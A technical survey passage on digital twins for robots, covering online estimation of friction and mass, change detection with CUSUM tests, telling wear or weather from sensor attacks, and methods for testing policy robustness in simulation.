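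Starting guesses matter because the program searches for the speed by trying values and moving towards better ones, and it can stop too early. *RigPI* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets a starting guess and a plausible range from a vision-language model, then refines the values with a simulator that can calculate how its output changes with each parameter.

A new estimate can also be worse than the old one. *ROBDT Executive Summary Report* (Kapellos, 2022) describes a twin of a planetary rover for the European Space Agency. The twin retrains its model of the wheels on the terrain at regular intervals or on request, and tests each new version on separate data before using it.

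### Fast and slow updates

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a program can revise its estimate after every measurement. Recursive least squares does this, and a forgetting factor λ makes old measurements count for less. After *k* measurements, the program minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda^{k-j}\big(y_j-\phi_j^{\top}\theta\big)^2,$$

where $y_j$ is a measured torque and $\phi_j$ contains the speed and acceleration that go with it. With λ = 1 every measurement counts equally, which suits constant parameters. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical for parameters that change slowly.

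Suppose each push of a box gives a reading of the floor's friction coefficient with a typical error of 0.05. The twin has taken 1,000 readings when the coefficient drops from 0.60 to 0.42.

| Forgetting factor | Typical error from noise | Readings until the lag is below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.029 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 219 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.002 | 8,000 |

An estimate that updates quickly also responds to noise, while one that updates slowly stays wrong long after the floor has changed. The best update speed depends on how often the floor changes and how serious an error would be.

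Forgetting also causes trouble when the robot stands still, because its new readings contain no information about friction while the program keeps giving the old ones less weight. With λ = 0.95, the adaptation gain, which governs how strongly the program reacts to the next error, grows about 170-fold over 100 such readings. A little noise can then make the estimate very inaccurate. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) reduces the problem by discarding old information only where new data can replace it.

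A twin can react sooner if it knows the cause of a change. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) note in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* that a temperature difference of 50 degrees changes a gearbox's friction parameters by 40% to 60%. Standard robots have no sensor in the lubricant, so they estimated its temperature from the heat that friction generates and a cheap sensor on the housing, with an average error of 1.3 degrees. A friction model that includes temperature can then adjust as the robot warms up, without relearning friction. The temperature estimate involves the same compromise between speed and stability. An earlier estimate took a few minutes to settle, and a higher gain cut this to less than a second but made the estimate noisy and unstable.

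### Policies that infer the conditions

A policy can also estimate the conditions as it acts. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) trains a recurrent network to predict a hidden quantity, such as mass or friction, from the robot's recent states and actions. The network can learn this because the simulator provides the true value during training. The policy receives the prediction as an extra input. In tests, the estimates came within 5% of the true values after a few steps.

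The table shows average rewards on five simulated tasks. Byrd and colleagues extended DreamerV2. SAC learns without a model of the dynamics, and rapid motor adaptation (RMA) also infers conditions from recent motion.

| Task | Hidden quantity | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | SAC | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Ground friction | 766 | 716 | 475 | 75 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | Its mass | 563 | 289 | 455 | 517 |
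| Throwing a ball | Its mass | 789 | 706 | 946 | 625 |
| Sorting objects by weight | Their mass | 555 | 168 | 75 | 82 |
| Moving to a target | Motor strength | 670 | 488 | 393 | 545 |

The estimate helped most in the last two tasks, where the right destination depends on the hidden quantity. In throwing, the policy has only a few steps to estimate the ball's hidden quantity before release, and SAC did better without estimating anything. Each method was trained only three times, and the pendulum scores varied too much to rank the methods reliably. RMA may also have needed more training than the experiment allowed.

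RMA condenses recent motion into a few numbers that help the policy, rather than estimating named quantities such as mass or friction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a version that uses the last 50 steps, or half a second. *TAM* (2026) turns such numbers directly into corrected motor torques. These numbers can capture effects for which the simulator has no parameter, such as soft ground, but an engineer cannot check them with a scale or a friction test.

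*Beyond Domain Randomization* compares several of these approaches on a simulated 19-kilogram two-legged robot. The robot had to either carry 15 kilograms or walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The table shows how often it carried out a ten-second command without failing.

| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization over a narrow range | 3% | 54% |
| RMA, trained on a wide range | 70% | 95% |
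| Training at identified mass and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Training in a learned model of the dynamics | 97% | 99% |

System identification worked well for the load but failed on the slippery floor, because it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89. The learned model used the same data, so the recordings contained useful information about the floor, but the identification program did not turn it into the right coefficient.

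### Correcting the equations

The learned model in that experiment is a neural network that replaces the simulator. The researchers trained it in simulation, adjusted it with about 30 minutes of data from the robot in its new conditions, and continued training the policy inside it. The policy performed much better when the data was varied. In a test with 40,000 recorded steps, it scored 0.15 when one policy had collected the data and 0.90 when 320 policies had. The model was reliable only over short runs. Training on 100-step runs generated by the model gave 94% success on the slippery floor, while 1,000-step runs gave 13%. On the real robot, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition, while the adapted one succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on oil.

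Engineers can also keep the simulator and learn only its errors. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes learned corrections to the robot's commands and motor torques, as well as changes to parameters. Engelbracht and colleagues add a term to the joint equation that varies with position and speed, so it can represent a door closer. This reduced the remaining error in the predicted force by 67% to 73% on doors and an oven, but by only 12% on a sliding door without a mechanism. The added term can absorb part of the damping, so the total force may be right even if the individual parameters are wrong. The term is valid only for positions that a person has probed.

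Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, correct the commands of a humanoid robot. They place the simulated robot in a recorded state, replay the recorded commands, and train a network μ to adjust them until the simulated motion matches the real one:

$$\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(s,a)-f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\,a+\mu(o)\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here *f* gives the real next state, $f_{\text{sim}}$ gives the simulated one, and *o* is the recent motion of the joints. The network trained on 6.5 minutes of walking data. Policies trained in the corrected simulator then used 20% less torque when running on the real robot and had 43% smaller errors when applying a set force, so the network helped with tasks it had not trained on.

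The replay has to begin in the right state. Raising the simulated robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves the force under its foot, and the network would learn to compensate for that error rather than for the motors. Fey and colleagues therefore estimate the foot position that reproduces the real contact forces.

### How long the past stays relevant

All these methods assume that conditions last long enough for old measurements to describe the next action. This is usually true of wear, temperature, a new payload or a wet floor, none of which responds to the twin's estimate. After the 43 readings in the example above, a twin with a forgetting factor of 0.95 can plan well on the slippery floor while it stays slippery. Before it has those readings, the robot needs a safety margin or a range of friction values, and a gentle brake test could reveal the slippery floor before the robot has to stop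 quickly.

An attacker can make past conditions a misleading guide to future ones. If they oil every other stretch of floor, the friction coefficient alternates between 0.60 and 0.42, and the same twin settles near 0.51, which is wrong on every stretch. An attacker who knows how the twin learns can also wait until it has settled on 0.60 and then oil the next bend, or falsify the measurements.

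## When twin and robot disagree, how can one tell wear or weather from an attack?

The residual alone cannot show why a twin and its robot disagree. Comparing sensors that work on different principles can often show whether the robot's surroundings have changed or its data are false. Determining whether somebody caused the problem on purpose requires further evidence, such as its timing or the robot's computer logs, and even that is sometimes inconclusive.

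### Detecting a change

Suppose a wheeled robot brakes from 2 metres per second and the twin predicts a stop in 34 centimetres. The measured distance normally has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres around that figure. If the friction coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.42, the robot travels about 15 centimetres too far, almost five standard deviations, and one stop is enough to raise the alarm. If friction falls only to 0.55, the robot travels 3 centimetres too far, which could easily be noise.

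A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects small changes by adding up residuals that lean the same way. Let $z_t$ be the residual at stop *t*, measured in standard deviations. The test keeps a running total,

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects changes in the other direction. In the run below, *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5, and friction falls to 0.55 after the third stop.

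| Stop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual $z_t$ | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Total $g_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes six stops after the change, although no single residual was above 2.1. On average, this test needs about 10 stops to detect a change of this size and gives a false alarm about once in 900 stops. An alarm triggered by a single residual above 3 would need about 44 stops and give slightly more false alarms.

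The alarm shows only that stops have become longer than predicted. Dust on the floor could produce this run, and so could an attacker who adds 3 centimetres to every recorded distance. *Online AutoML* (2026) warns against treating drift in networks of connected devices as proof of an attack. When attackers mislabelled some of the training data, the alarms from a drift detector did not clearly coincide with the altered samples.

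An attacker can also avoid sudden changes. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), detectors on drones respond well when a false reading jumps but raise no alarm for a long time when it drifts slowly.

### A robot that seems to brake weakly

Suppose the robot's wheel encoder, which measures how fast the wheels turn, shows it slowing at 4.1 metres per second squared instead of the expected 5.9. The brakes hold the wheels just short of skidding, so wheel speed should match the robot's speed. The coefficient of friction may have fallen from 0.60 to 0.42, or it may be unchanged and somebody may be falsifying the encoder's readings. The encoder data would be the same in either case, but the robot also has an accelerometer, which measures the braking force without using the wheels.

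| Explanation | Encoder (m/s²) | Accelerometer (m/s²) | Real stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction has fallen to 0.42 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 49 cm |
| Encoder readings are false | 4.1 | 5.9 | 34 cm |
| Robot is on a 10° downhill ramp | 4.1 | 5.8 | 49 cm |

The ramp is harmless, but it produces almost exactly the same mismatch as the attack. An accelerometer does not measure the pull of gravity down the slope, so it shows strong braking while the robot slows only gently. The mismatch is therefore inconclusive until the twin accounts for the slope.

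Even then, the comparison distinguishes a slippery floor from false data but doesn't establish whether either was caused deliberately. A saboteur could produce the first row by oiling the floor, and a broken encoder could produce the second without any attacker.

With more sensors, engineers can narrow down which part is wrong. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes building a separate residual for each possible fault, one that the other faults do not affect. For example, a residual that leaves out the encoder stays near zero when only the encoder is wrong. This requires enough other sensors to predict the same motion.

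Wear usually builds up over weeks, and rain should affect every robot that crosses the same yard, so a deviation that appears only when one robot approaches a sharp bend is more suspicious. But weather can also affect a single sensor. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that fog, rain, shadows and lens flare often resemble attacks on a drone's camera and cause false alarms.

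The robot's computers may hold more direct evidence of an attack, such as an unfamiliar program or a message that changed as it crossed the network. Udeshi and colleagues propose a robot twin that injects sensor faults and false readings while recording both the simulated motion and signals from the computer. These recordings could show which computer activity accompanies each kind of disturbance.

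### Evidence from robots

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested cross-checking on a small wheeled robot, the Khepera. Their program predicts the robot's next position from its commands and compares the prediction with three sensors, including a wheel encoder and a laser scanner. If one sensor differs from the prediction and the others do not, the program reports an attack on that sensor. If the sensors match each other but not the prediction, it reports an attack on the motors.

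In 20 experiments, false alarms and missed detections both averaged below 1%, and detection took at most 0.4 seconds on average. The method needs only one of the three sensors to be uncorrupted. However, the program treats outside disturbances as random noise that averages to zero. A wet floor would slow the robot consistently and all three sensors would agree, so the program would probably report an attack on the motors.

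*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) checked a Yaskawa factory arm with an overhead camera that the arm's own computer did not control. A program estimated the joint angles from the video and compared them with the encoder readings. To imitate an attack, the researchers lowered the gripper's final position by 0.2 to 5 centimetres while replaying encoder data from a normal cycle to hide the change. The program raised frequent alarms soon after the attack began, even at 0.2 centimetres.

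The camera's angle estimates were off by about 2 degrees on average, but the arm repeated the same cycle, so the program could learn the usual error at each point in it. The threshold allowed false alarms in 0.5% of video frames, or about three per 21-second cycle, which is too many for a factory to stop the line each time. Aftabi and colleagues suggest that adding up evidence over time, as a CUSUM test does, could shorten the delay in detection, but they did not do this. They tested only attacks, but a knock that moved the camera would also make the two sets of angles disagree.

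In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), a mobile robot that drifted off course identified a fan as the cause, and then treated the next fan it saw as a risk. That study did not include attacks, and none of these three experiments required a robot to distinguish between wear, weather and an attacker. Sabouri rates most defences for the perception of four-legged robots as experimental.

### Evidence from industrial plants

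The closest studies of this question concern oil wells, water systems and power equipment, not robots. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* simulates four wells with 15 instruments under changing weather and normal variations in operation. Its twin checks twelve physical relations, such as whether the flows from the four wells add up to the flow in the shared pipe. A classifier trained on examples with known causes uses six hours of residuals to estimate the probabilities of normal operation, a faulty instrument, weather and an attack.

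The classifier labelled 90% of the six-hour windows correctly. Its macro-F1 score, which gives the four possibilities equal weight and penalizes both missed cases and false labels, was 0.818 out of 1. Without a twin, the score fell to about 0.58. These figures exclude windows where the deviation was too small to see. Including them lowers the score from 0.818 to 0.723.

| True cause | Detected | Typical delay | Cause correct at alarm | Cause correct 6 hours later |
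|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The program detected attacks fastest but was worst at identifying them as attacks, because it raised the alarm when there was still little evidence and an attack looked much like a fault. Some attacks can't be reliably distinguished from faults by any classifier, because the simulator produces nearly the same statistics for both. This happens when a single instrument drifts or an attacker slowly falsifies a single instrument's readings. Attackers who knew the twin's equations were even more successful. The program detected 45% of those attacks and attributed only 2% to an attacker.

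The study therefore chooses an action by its expected cost instead of acting on the likeliest cause:

$$\min_{a}\;\sum_{c} p_c\,\mathrm{Cost}(c,a),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of cause *c*. Suppose a fault has a probability of 80% and an attack 20%. In the study's illustrative units, maintenance costs 1 if the cause is a fault and 50 if it is an attack, an average of 10.8. Calling the security team costs 8 or 2, an average of 6.8. Asking an analyst costs 3 or 6, an average of 3.6, so the analyst is the best choice even though a fault is four times as likely. With these costs, maintenance is best only if the chance of an attack is below about 4%, and the security team only if it is above about 56%.

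Acting on the most likely cause cost 8.80 per episode on average, about twice as much as calling security for every alarm (4.28). Allowing analyst review lowered the cost to 3.18, and waiting six hours before deciding lowered it to 2.56. Some version of the cost-based rule was cheapest in all 144 tested combinations of costs and attack rates, though sometimes by a small margin. But these figures exclude the harm an attack does during those six hours, and a robot about to brake has less than a second to decide.

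Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, study how to detect anomalies, but not how to identify their cause. Their twin learns from normal operation and predicts up to ten time steps ahead. A program measures how unusual the pattern of prediction errors is and applies a CUSUM test to the result. On data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, it detected all 35 attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. Their reported "98%" is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate.

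Delaying the twin's data by ten steps barely changed the result on SWaT. On BATADAL, a simulated water network, the method found only two of five attacks with timely data and four with delayed data. Kampourakis and colleagues do not try to tell attacks from harmless causes, and they have not tested a twin whose equations have become outdated, so worn machinery might set off the same alarm as an attack.

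Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, look for the cause in computer records. They study software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources, and compare three records of the same quantity: the field measurement, the network message and the program's log. In one case, all three showed the same abnormal value, which pointed to a physical fault. In another, the field measurement was about 1.16 million but the message and log both showed 1.43 million, so somebody had probably altered the value in transit. When the inputs were normal but a later calculation was not, the likely cause was tampering with the program's memory.

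The same comparison would work for a robot's encoder count, which passes from the motor controller through a network to the planner. It would not reveal an attacker who falsified the count at its source, because all the records would agree. Ahsan and colleagues present five constructed cases and no accuracy figures, and an analyst still selects the relevant events and draws the conclusion. In the fifth case, designed to show a failure, an attacker altered a message during a real equipment fault, and the analysis found the tampering but missed the fault.

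### The conflict between adapting and resisting

A twin has to follow real changes, so an attacker can mislead it with false readings that change slowly. Suppose a floor's true friction coefficient is 0.42 and the twin updates its estimate after every stop, with the forgetting factor of 0.95 used earlier. An attacker raises the reported friction by a further 0.0001 at each stop. The estimate trails the false readings by only about 0.002, or 4% of the typical noise in one reading, so a CUSUM test gives hardly any extra alarms. After 1,800 stops the twin's estimate is 0.60, and it allows 34 centimetres for a stop that takes the robot 49.

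If workers had gradually cleaned an oily floor, the readings could have been exactly the same, and the twin would have been right to follow them. When a sensor starts to disagree, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests giving it less weight if its errors look like noise, and estimating and correcting the error if it looks like a constant bias. Correcting the error keeps a useful sensor in service, but it also lets an attacker choose the correction.

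False data can also outlast the attack. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that if a program stores old examples and reuses them at every update, it will keep learning from any that are corrupted.

A twin that does not adapt to new conditions becomes inaccurate. In the oilfield study, when the system was moved unchanged to a site with different wells and a warmer climate, its score fell to 0.15 and it classified every alarm as an attack. Re-estimating the twin's parameters from 60 normal episodes restored the score to 0.83. This works only if the 60 episodes are normal, since the effects of any attack already under way would become part of the new baseline.

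Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, express the conflict as a formula. They consider a program that learns continuously while an attacker watches its estimates and adapts the false data. They choose the program's settings φ, such as its learning rate, to minimize

$$b(\phi)+\kappa\,c(\phi),$$

where *b* is the expected error without an attacker, *c* is an upper limit on the average error that any such attacker can cause, and κ is the weight the engineer gives to attacks. A larger κ gives more protection and usually less accuracy on ordinary days. So far they can calculate the limit for simple tasks, such as estimating an average, and not for a full robot twin.

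### What the defences cost

Limiting how fast the twin updates its estimates slows an attacker, but it also delays the response to real changes. If the friction estimate can change by at most 0.01 per hour, an attacker needs 18 hours to raise it from 0.42 to 0.60, and the twin needs just as long to lower it from 0.60 to 0.42 after sudden rain. Engineers can let the estimate fall quickly and rise slowly, because a robot that underestimates its grip only drives too cautiously. An attacker could then slow a whole fleet with a few false readings, but that may be more acceptable than a collision.

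Bounds that reject physically impossible values work well if the attacker controls only some of the data. Suppose one reading in ten is false and the true friction coefficient is 0.42. To raise the average to 0.60, the false readings would have to be about 2.2, far too high for a warehouse floor. If the twin rejects everything above 0.80, the attacker can raise the average only to about 0.46. Bounds do nothing against an attacker who controls every reading and reports a plausible 0.60. Tight bounds may also reject correct readings from an unusual floor.

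An independent physical check can protect a twin's learning process. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated water-treatment plant whose twin regularly retrained on data that were up to 10% false. The check relies on the rule that the volume of water in a tank must change by the inflow minus the outflow. If the twin and the sensors agree but their values break this rule, the twin has probably learned from false data. If they disagree and the sensor readings follow the rule, the twin is wrong. The program treats the error as an attack if the gap between twin and sensors opens within an hour, and as a maintenance problem if it opens over weeks.

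These rules cut the share of attacks that led the twin to allow an unsafe action from 78.5% to 12.1%. They have two evident gaps. A slow attack can look like wear, and an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings and the command records together can make the amounts of water appear consistent.

Human review handles ambiguous cases better than a fixed rule, but it takes people and time. In the oilfield study, the policy that triggered review at the moment of the alarm sent 55% of abnormal episodes to an analyst.

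While the cause is unknown, the robot can act in a way that is safe under several explanations. For example, driving 16% slower makes up for a 30% loss of friction, whether rain, wear or a saboteur made the floor slippery. Slowing down does not protect a robot whose speed reading is false, since it may be travelling faster than the reading shows.

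## How is each kind of robustness tested?

Engineers can test robustness to environmental variation by sampling the conditions a robot is likely to meet, but to test robustness to attack, they have to search for conditions that make it fail. They can run both kinds of test in a digital twin, but the results are only useful if the twin fails under the same conditions as the robot.

Suppose a policy passes 300 tests in a row, each with friction, mass and other parameters drawn at random from the distribution they would have in service. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

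The policy could still fail every time in a small region of parameter values. If that region accounts for 0.5% of the draws, the chance that 300 random tests all miss it is $0.995^{300}$, or about 22%. In ordinary service the robot would fail about once in 200 runs, which is consistent with the 1% limit. But an attacker who can set the parameters would choose values from this region and make the robot fail every time. Random testing therefore puts an upper limit on the estimated risk from the environment but provides little evidence about robustness to attack.

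The limit holds only if the draws match the conditions in service. If the engineers never sampled a wet floor, 300 successes are no evidence that the robot can handle one. They also need new draws after every change to the policy, because a policy adjusted until it passes one set of 300 tests may still fail on others. With no failures in *n* tests, the limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 tests. At a minute each, these would take 500 hours on one physical robot, which is a good reason to run them on a twin.

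### Sweeps

A random test gives an overall failure rate but may not show which parameter caused the failures. In a sweep, engineers change one parameter in steps and hold the others fixed. *PiHand* (2026) did this for three policies that control a simulated hand. Changing the friction of the surfaces affected all three similarly, but when the objects were four times as heavy, the policies lost 12%, 53% and 67% of their success rates, a difference that a sweep of friction alone would not have shown.

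Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a robot braking from 2 metres per second must stop within 60 centimetres to avoid a collision. On a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.42, it stops in 49 centimetres. On a 10° downhill ramp with a coefficient of 0.60, it also stops in 49 centimetres. On the same ramp with a coefficient of 0.42, it needs 85 centimetres, which exceeds the limit.

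A joint sweep varies several parameters together. Engineers usually sample the combinations because trying them all soon becomes impossible. Five values for each of 13 parameters make 1.2 billion combinations. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varied 13 properties at once in 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Five robot-control models succeeded in 77% to 93% of attempts when only appearance and layout changed, and in 32% to 44% when the physical properties changed too.

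These lower figures don't show how often a robot would fail in a real workplace, because some of the test conditions were extreme. The friction coefficient could be as low as 0.01, which is more slippery than most ice, and an object's mass could be as little as an eighth of normal or as much as four times normal. The 13 properties also included camera position and table height, so friction and mass account for only part of the drop. But the benchmark left out conditions in which a scripted expert failed, and a robot in service may encounter those too.

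Engineers can also keep a range of values out of training and use it only for testing, as Kim and Sreenath did when they doubled the maximum load on their quadrotor. In a related test, *APEX* (2026), a method for precise manipulation, kept a high success rate on a simulated peg-insertion task when researchers raised the inertia of the arm's motors beyond its typical range. Such tests show how a policy performs at the values tested, but not at every value outside its training range.

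### Averages and worst results

An average over a range of conditions can hide poor performance in some of them. In *DexRepNet++* (2026), a simulated robotic hand grasped objects successfully in 90.8% of attempts when friction varied at random, but in only 82.9% when the friction coefficient was 0.2. A buyer whose products are all slippery needs to know the second figure.

The worst result is more informative about weak points, but it depends on the number of tests. The worst of 10 random draws typically lies around the bottom 9% of possible results, and the worst of 1,000 around the bottom 0.1%. Two worst results are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of tests. By contrast, the fifth percentile and the mean of the worst 5% (the conditional value at risk) each approach a fixed value as the number of tests grows.

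Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same success rate may also differ greatly in robustness. A robot that always stops 1 centimetre from a shelf and one that always stops 20 centimetres away both succeed every time, but the first has much less room to slide if the floor is slippery.

### Searching for failures

A search uses this kind of margin to find failures quickly. The program runs a test, measures how close the robot came to failing, and changes the conditions in the direction that reduces the margin. For the braking robot, with 60 centimetres in which to stop, a search might go like this:

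| Test | Friction coefficient | Downhill slope | Stopping distance | Space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0° | 34 cm | 26 cm |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0° | 41 cm | 19 cm |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5° | 50 cm | 10 cm |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10° | 64 cm | −4 cm |

The first three tests all succeed, so a program that recorded only success or failure would have no basis for choosing a direction. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions several search tools, including S-TaLiRo, which looks for simulated runs that break requirements about what must happen and when, and DriveFuzz, which alters driving scenarios to find dangerous behaviour. Training an adversary is another way to search. Shi and colleagues trained one that made a simulated ANYmal fall every time, although 1,000 standard push tests had caused no falls.

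Searching for failures is a suitable way to test robustness to attack because an attacker also looks for them. The search program should be able to change whatever the attacker can change under the threat model, which may include sensor readings and command timing as well as friction and mass.

The share of tests that fail in a search does not show how often the robot will fail in use. Once the program has found the slippery ramp, it may run 100 more tests nearby and record 80 failures. If the robot meets such a ramp once in 1,000 journeys, and no other conditions make it fail, it will fail on about 0.1% of its journeys, not 80%. To calculate this rate, the engineers need to know how often the dangerous conditions occur, which the search does not measure.

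A search that finds no failures may have missed the worst case, so its result is most useful if the engineers report what the program could change and how many tests it ran.

### Injecting faults

EAST takes a more systematic approach. It deliberately introduces faults into a simulation and checks whether the robot breaks a safety rule, regardless of whether it completes its task. Its eight types of fault affect different parts of the system:

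- **Vision:** hiding the target object in the camera image.
- **Instructions:** leaving out the target, or swapping the roles of two objects or arms.
- **Surroundings:** moving an object, or changing its friction.
- **Actions:** overriding a gripper command, delaying an arm's commands, or changing when one arm lets go during a handover.

Tian and colleagues tested six tasks: handing a block from one arm to the other, hammering a block, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave, and adjusting a bottle. They used two families of policy, ACT and RDT. Both take camera images and joint positions as input, and RDT also takes written instructions. Some faults apply only to certain tasks or policies, so there were 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault.

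An experiment compared EAST with two other ways of choosing tests, allowing each 600 attempts over five repetitions. One drew tests at random from those that made sense for the task, and the other always used the first suitable fault on a list.

| Choice of tests | Valid tests | Combinations covered in each repetition | Valid tests with a safety violation | Distinct patterns of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
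| EAST | 515 | 63 | 35% | 27 |
| Random | 546 | 53–59 | 36% | 39 |
| First on the list | 600 | 12 | 41% | 8 |

EAST covered the most combinations, but random choice found more distinct patterns of violation. All three methods used the same tasks and policies, so the violation rates partly reflect the choice of tests.

In 82 of EAST's 515 valid tests, the robot completed the task but broke a safety rule. In one case, the altered instruction told it to put the plate on the container. The robot released the container in the wrong place but later met the success criterion, so the mistake would not show up in the success rate alone.

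How much harm each fault did is less clear. In a separate experiment with 200 tests of each type, violations occurred in 34% of the tests that changed friction, and in 33.5% or 34% of the tests for each of four quite different faults. Some of these violations might have happened without any fault. The runs without faults cannot show whether they would have, because EAST counts a safety failure only if the policy has met the condition the fault was meant to create.

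EAST fixes all its tests in advance instead of using early results to choose later ones, so it is not a search. An attacker could cause some of the faults it tests, but EAST does not look for the most harmful version of each fault. All the tests ran in a simulator called RoboTwin, and Tian and colleagues leave trials on physical robots to future work.

### When the simulator is at fault

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from RoboTwin. A robot put a can in a basket and let go, and within 4 milliseconds the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The physics software had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall by about 2 centimetres, and pushed them apart in a single step.

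The policy failed 23 of 90 attempts at this task. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the failures with the same robot commands but limited how fast the simulator could separate objects, 18 succeeded. The problem was concentrated in five tasks involving thin-walled containers or bowls, and EAST used none of those tasks. Searching for failures is especially vulnerable to such errors, because the search will find failures caused by the simulator as readily as those caused by the policy.

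Aljalbout and colleagues describe a cheap check called offline replay error. Engineers record a real run, repeat its commands in the twin without any correction, and calculate

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $s_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $s_t^{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real states at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. This tests the twin's predictions, whereas sweeps and searches test the policy's decisions. A low error on a dry floor is no evidence that the twin will be accurate on a wet one.

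### Rank agreement

A twin can be wrong about success rates and still put policies in the right order. Suppose engineers test four policies on a robot and in two twins:

| Policy | Robot | Twin 1 | Twin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| B | 76% | 55% | 77% |
| C | 72% | 50% | 70% |
| D | 68% | 41% | 71% |

Twin 1 is too pessimistic by more than 22 points on average, but its order is perfect. Twin 2 is off by less than 3 points on average, but it puts B ahead of A and D ahead of C. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. For *n* policies without ties, it is

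$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks. It is 1 for Twin 1 and 0.6 for Twin 2. An engineer choosing a policy should use Twin 1, while one who needs a rough success rate should use Twin 2.

Spearman's measure treats all swaps alike, even between policies that are almost equally good. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for how much the swapped policies differ in real performance. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real performance gap between it and any policy that the twin wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these gaps over all policies. The result is zero for Twin 1 and 4 points for Twin 2.

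Real twins often resemble Twin 1. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, but the comparison between policies held. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons, although simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the collision error, the simulated ranking of five models followed the ranking on a real robot.

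A twin can also rank conditions by difficulty. In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a twin of a Franka arm's workspace from a smartphone video. The arm had to insert a hexagonal block into a slot. The researchers divided the workspace into a grid and ran the same policy five times in each cell, both on the robot and in the twin. Success rates could differ between the two, but the regions ranked from easy to hard in much the same order. The researchers could therefore use the twin to find where the robot most needed practice, and they chose starting positions for training on the real arm accordingly.

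Xu and colleagues do not give a rank correlation, and five attempts per cell are too few for a precise order. If the true success rates in two cells are 80% and 60%, five attempts in each will tie the cells about 21% of the time and reverse their order about 14% of the time. The twin also moved objects along set paths instead of calculating how forces would move them, so the test provides no evidence about friction or mass, even though they attribute some of the real failures to friction between the block and the board.

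When testing robustness to environmental variation, engineers can use a twin's reliable ranking of conditions by difficulty to help decide where to run their limited physical tests, but they still need those tests to estimate a failure rate. The ranking is less useful for judging robustness to attack, because an attacker may need only one dangerous condition that the twin rates as easy.

### Does the twin help?

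A twin that sends commands to its robot needs another kind of test, to show whether those commands keep the robot on course when something goes wrong. Castiglioni, Lanotte and colleagues (2024) present DT-STARK, a tool for this, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Twins Through Statistical Model Checking*. The user states a requirement in formal logic, and the tool estimates from many simulated runs whether the system meets it.

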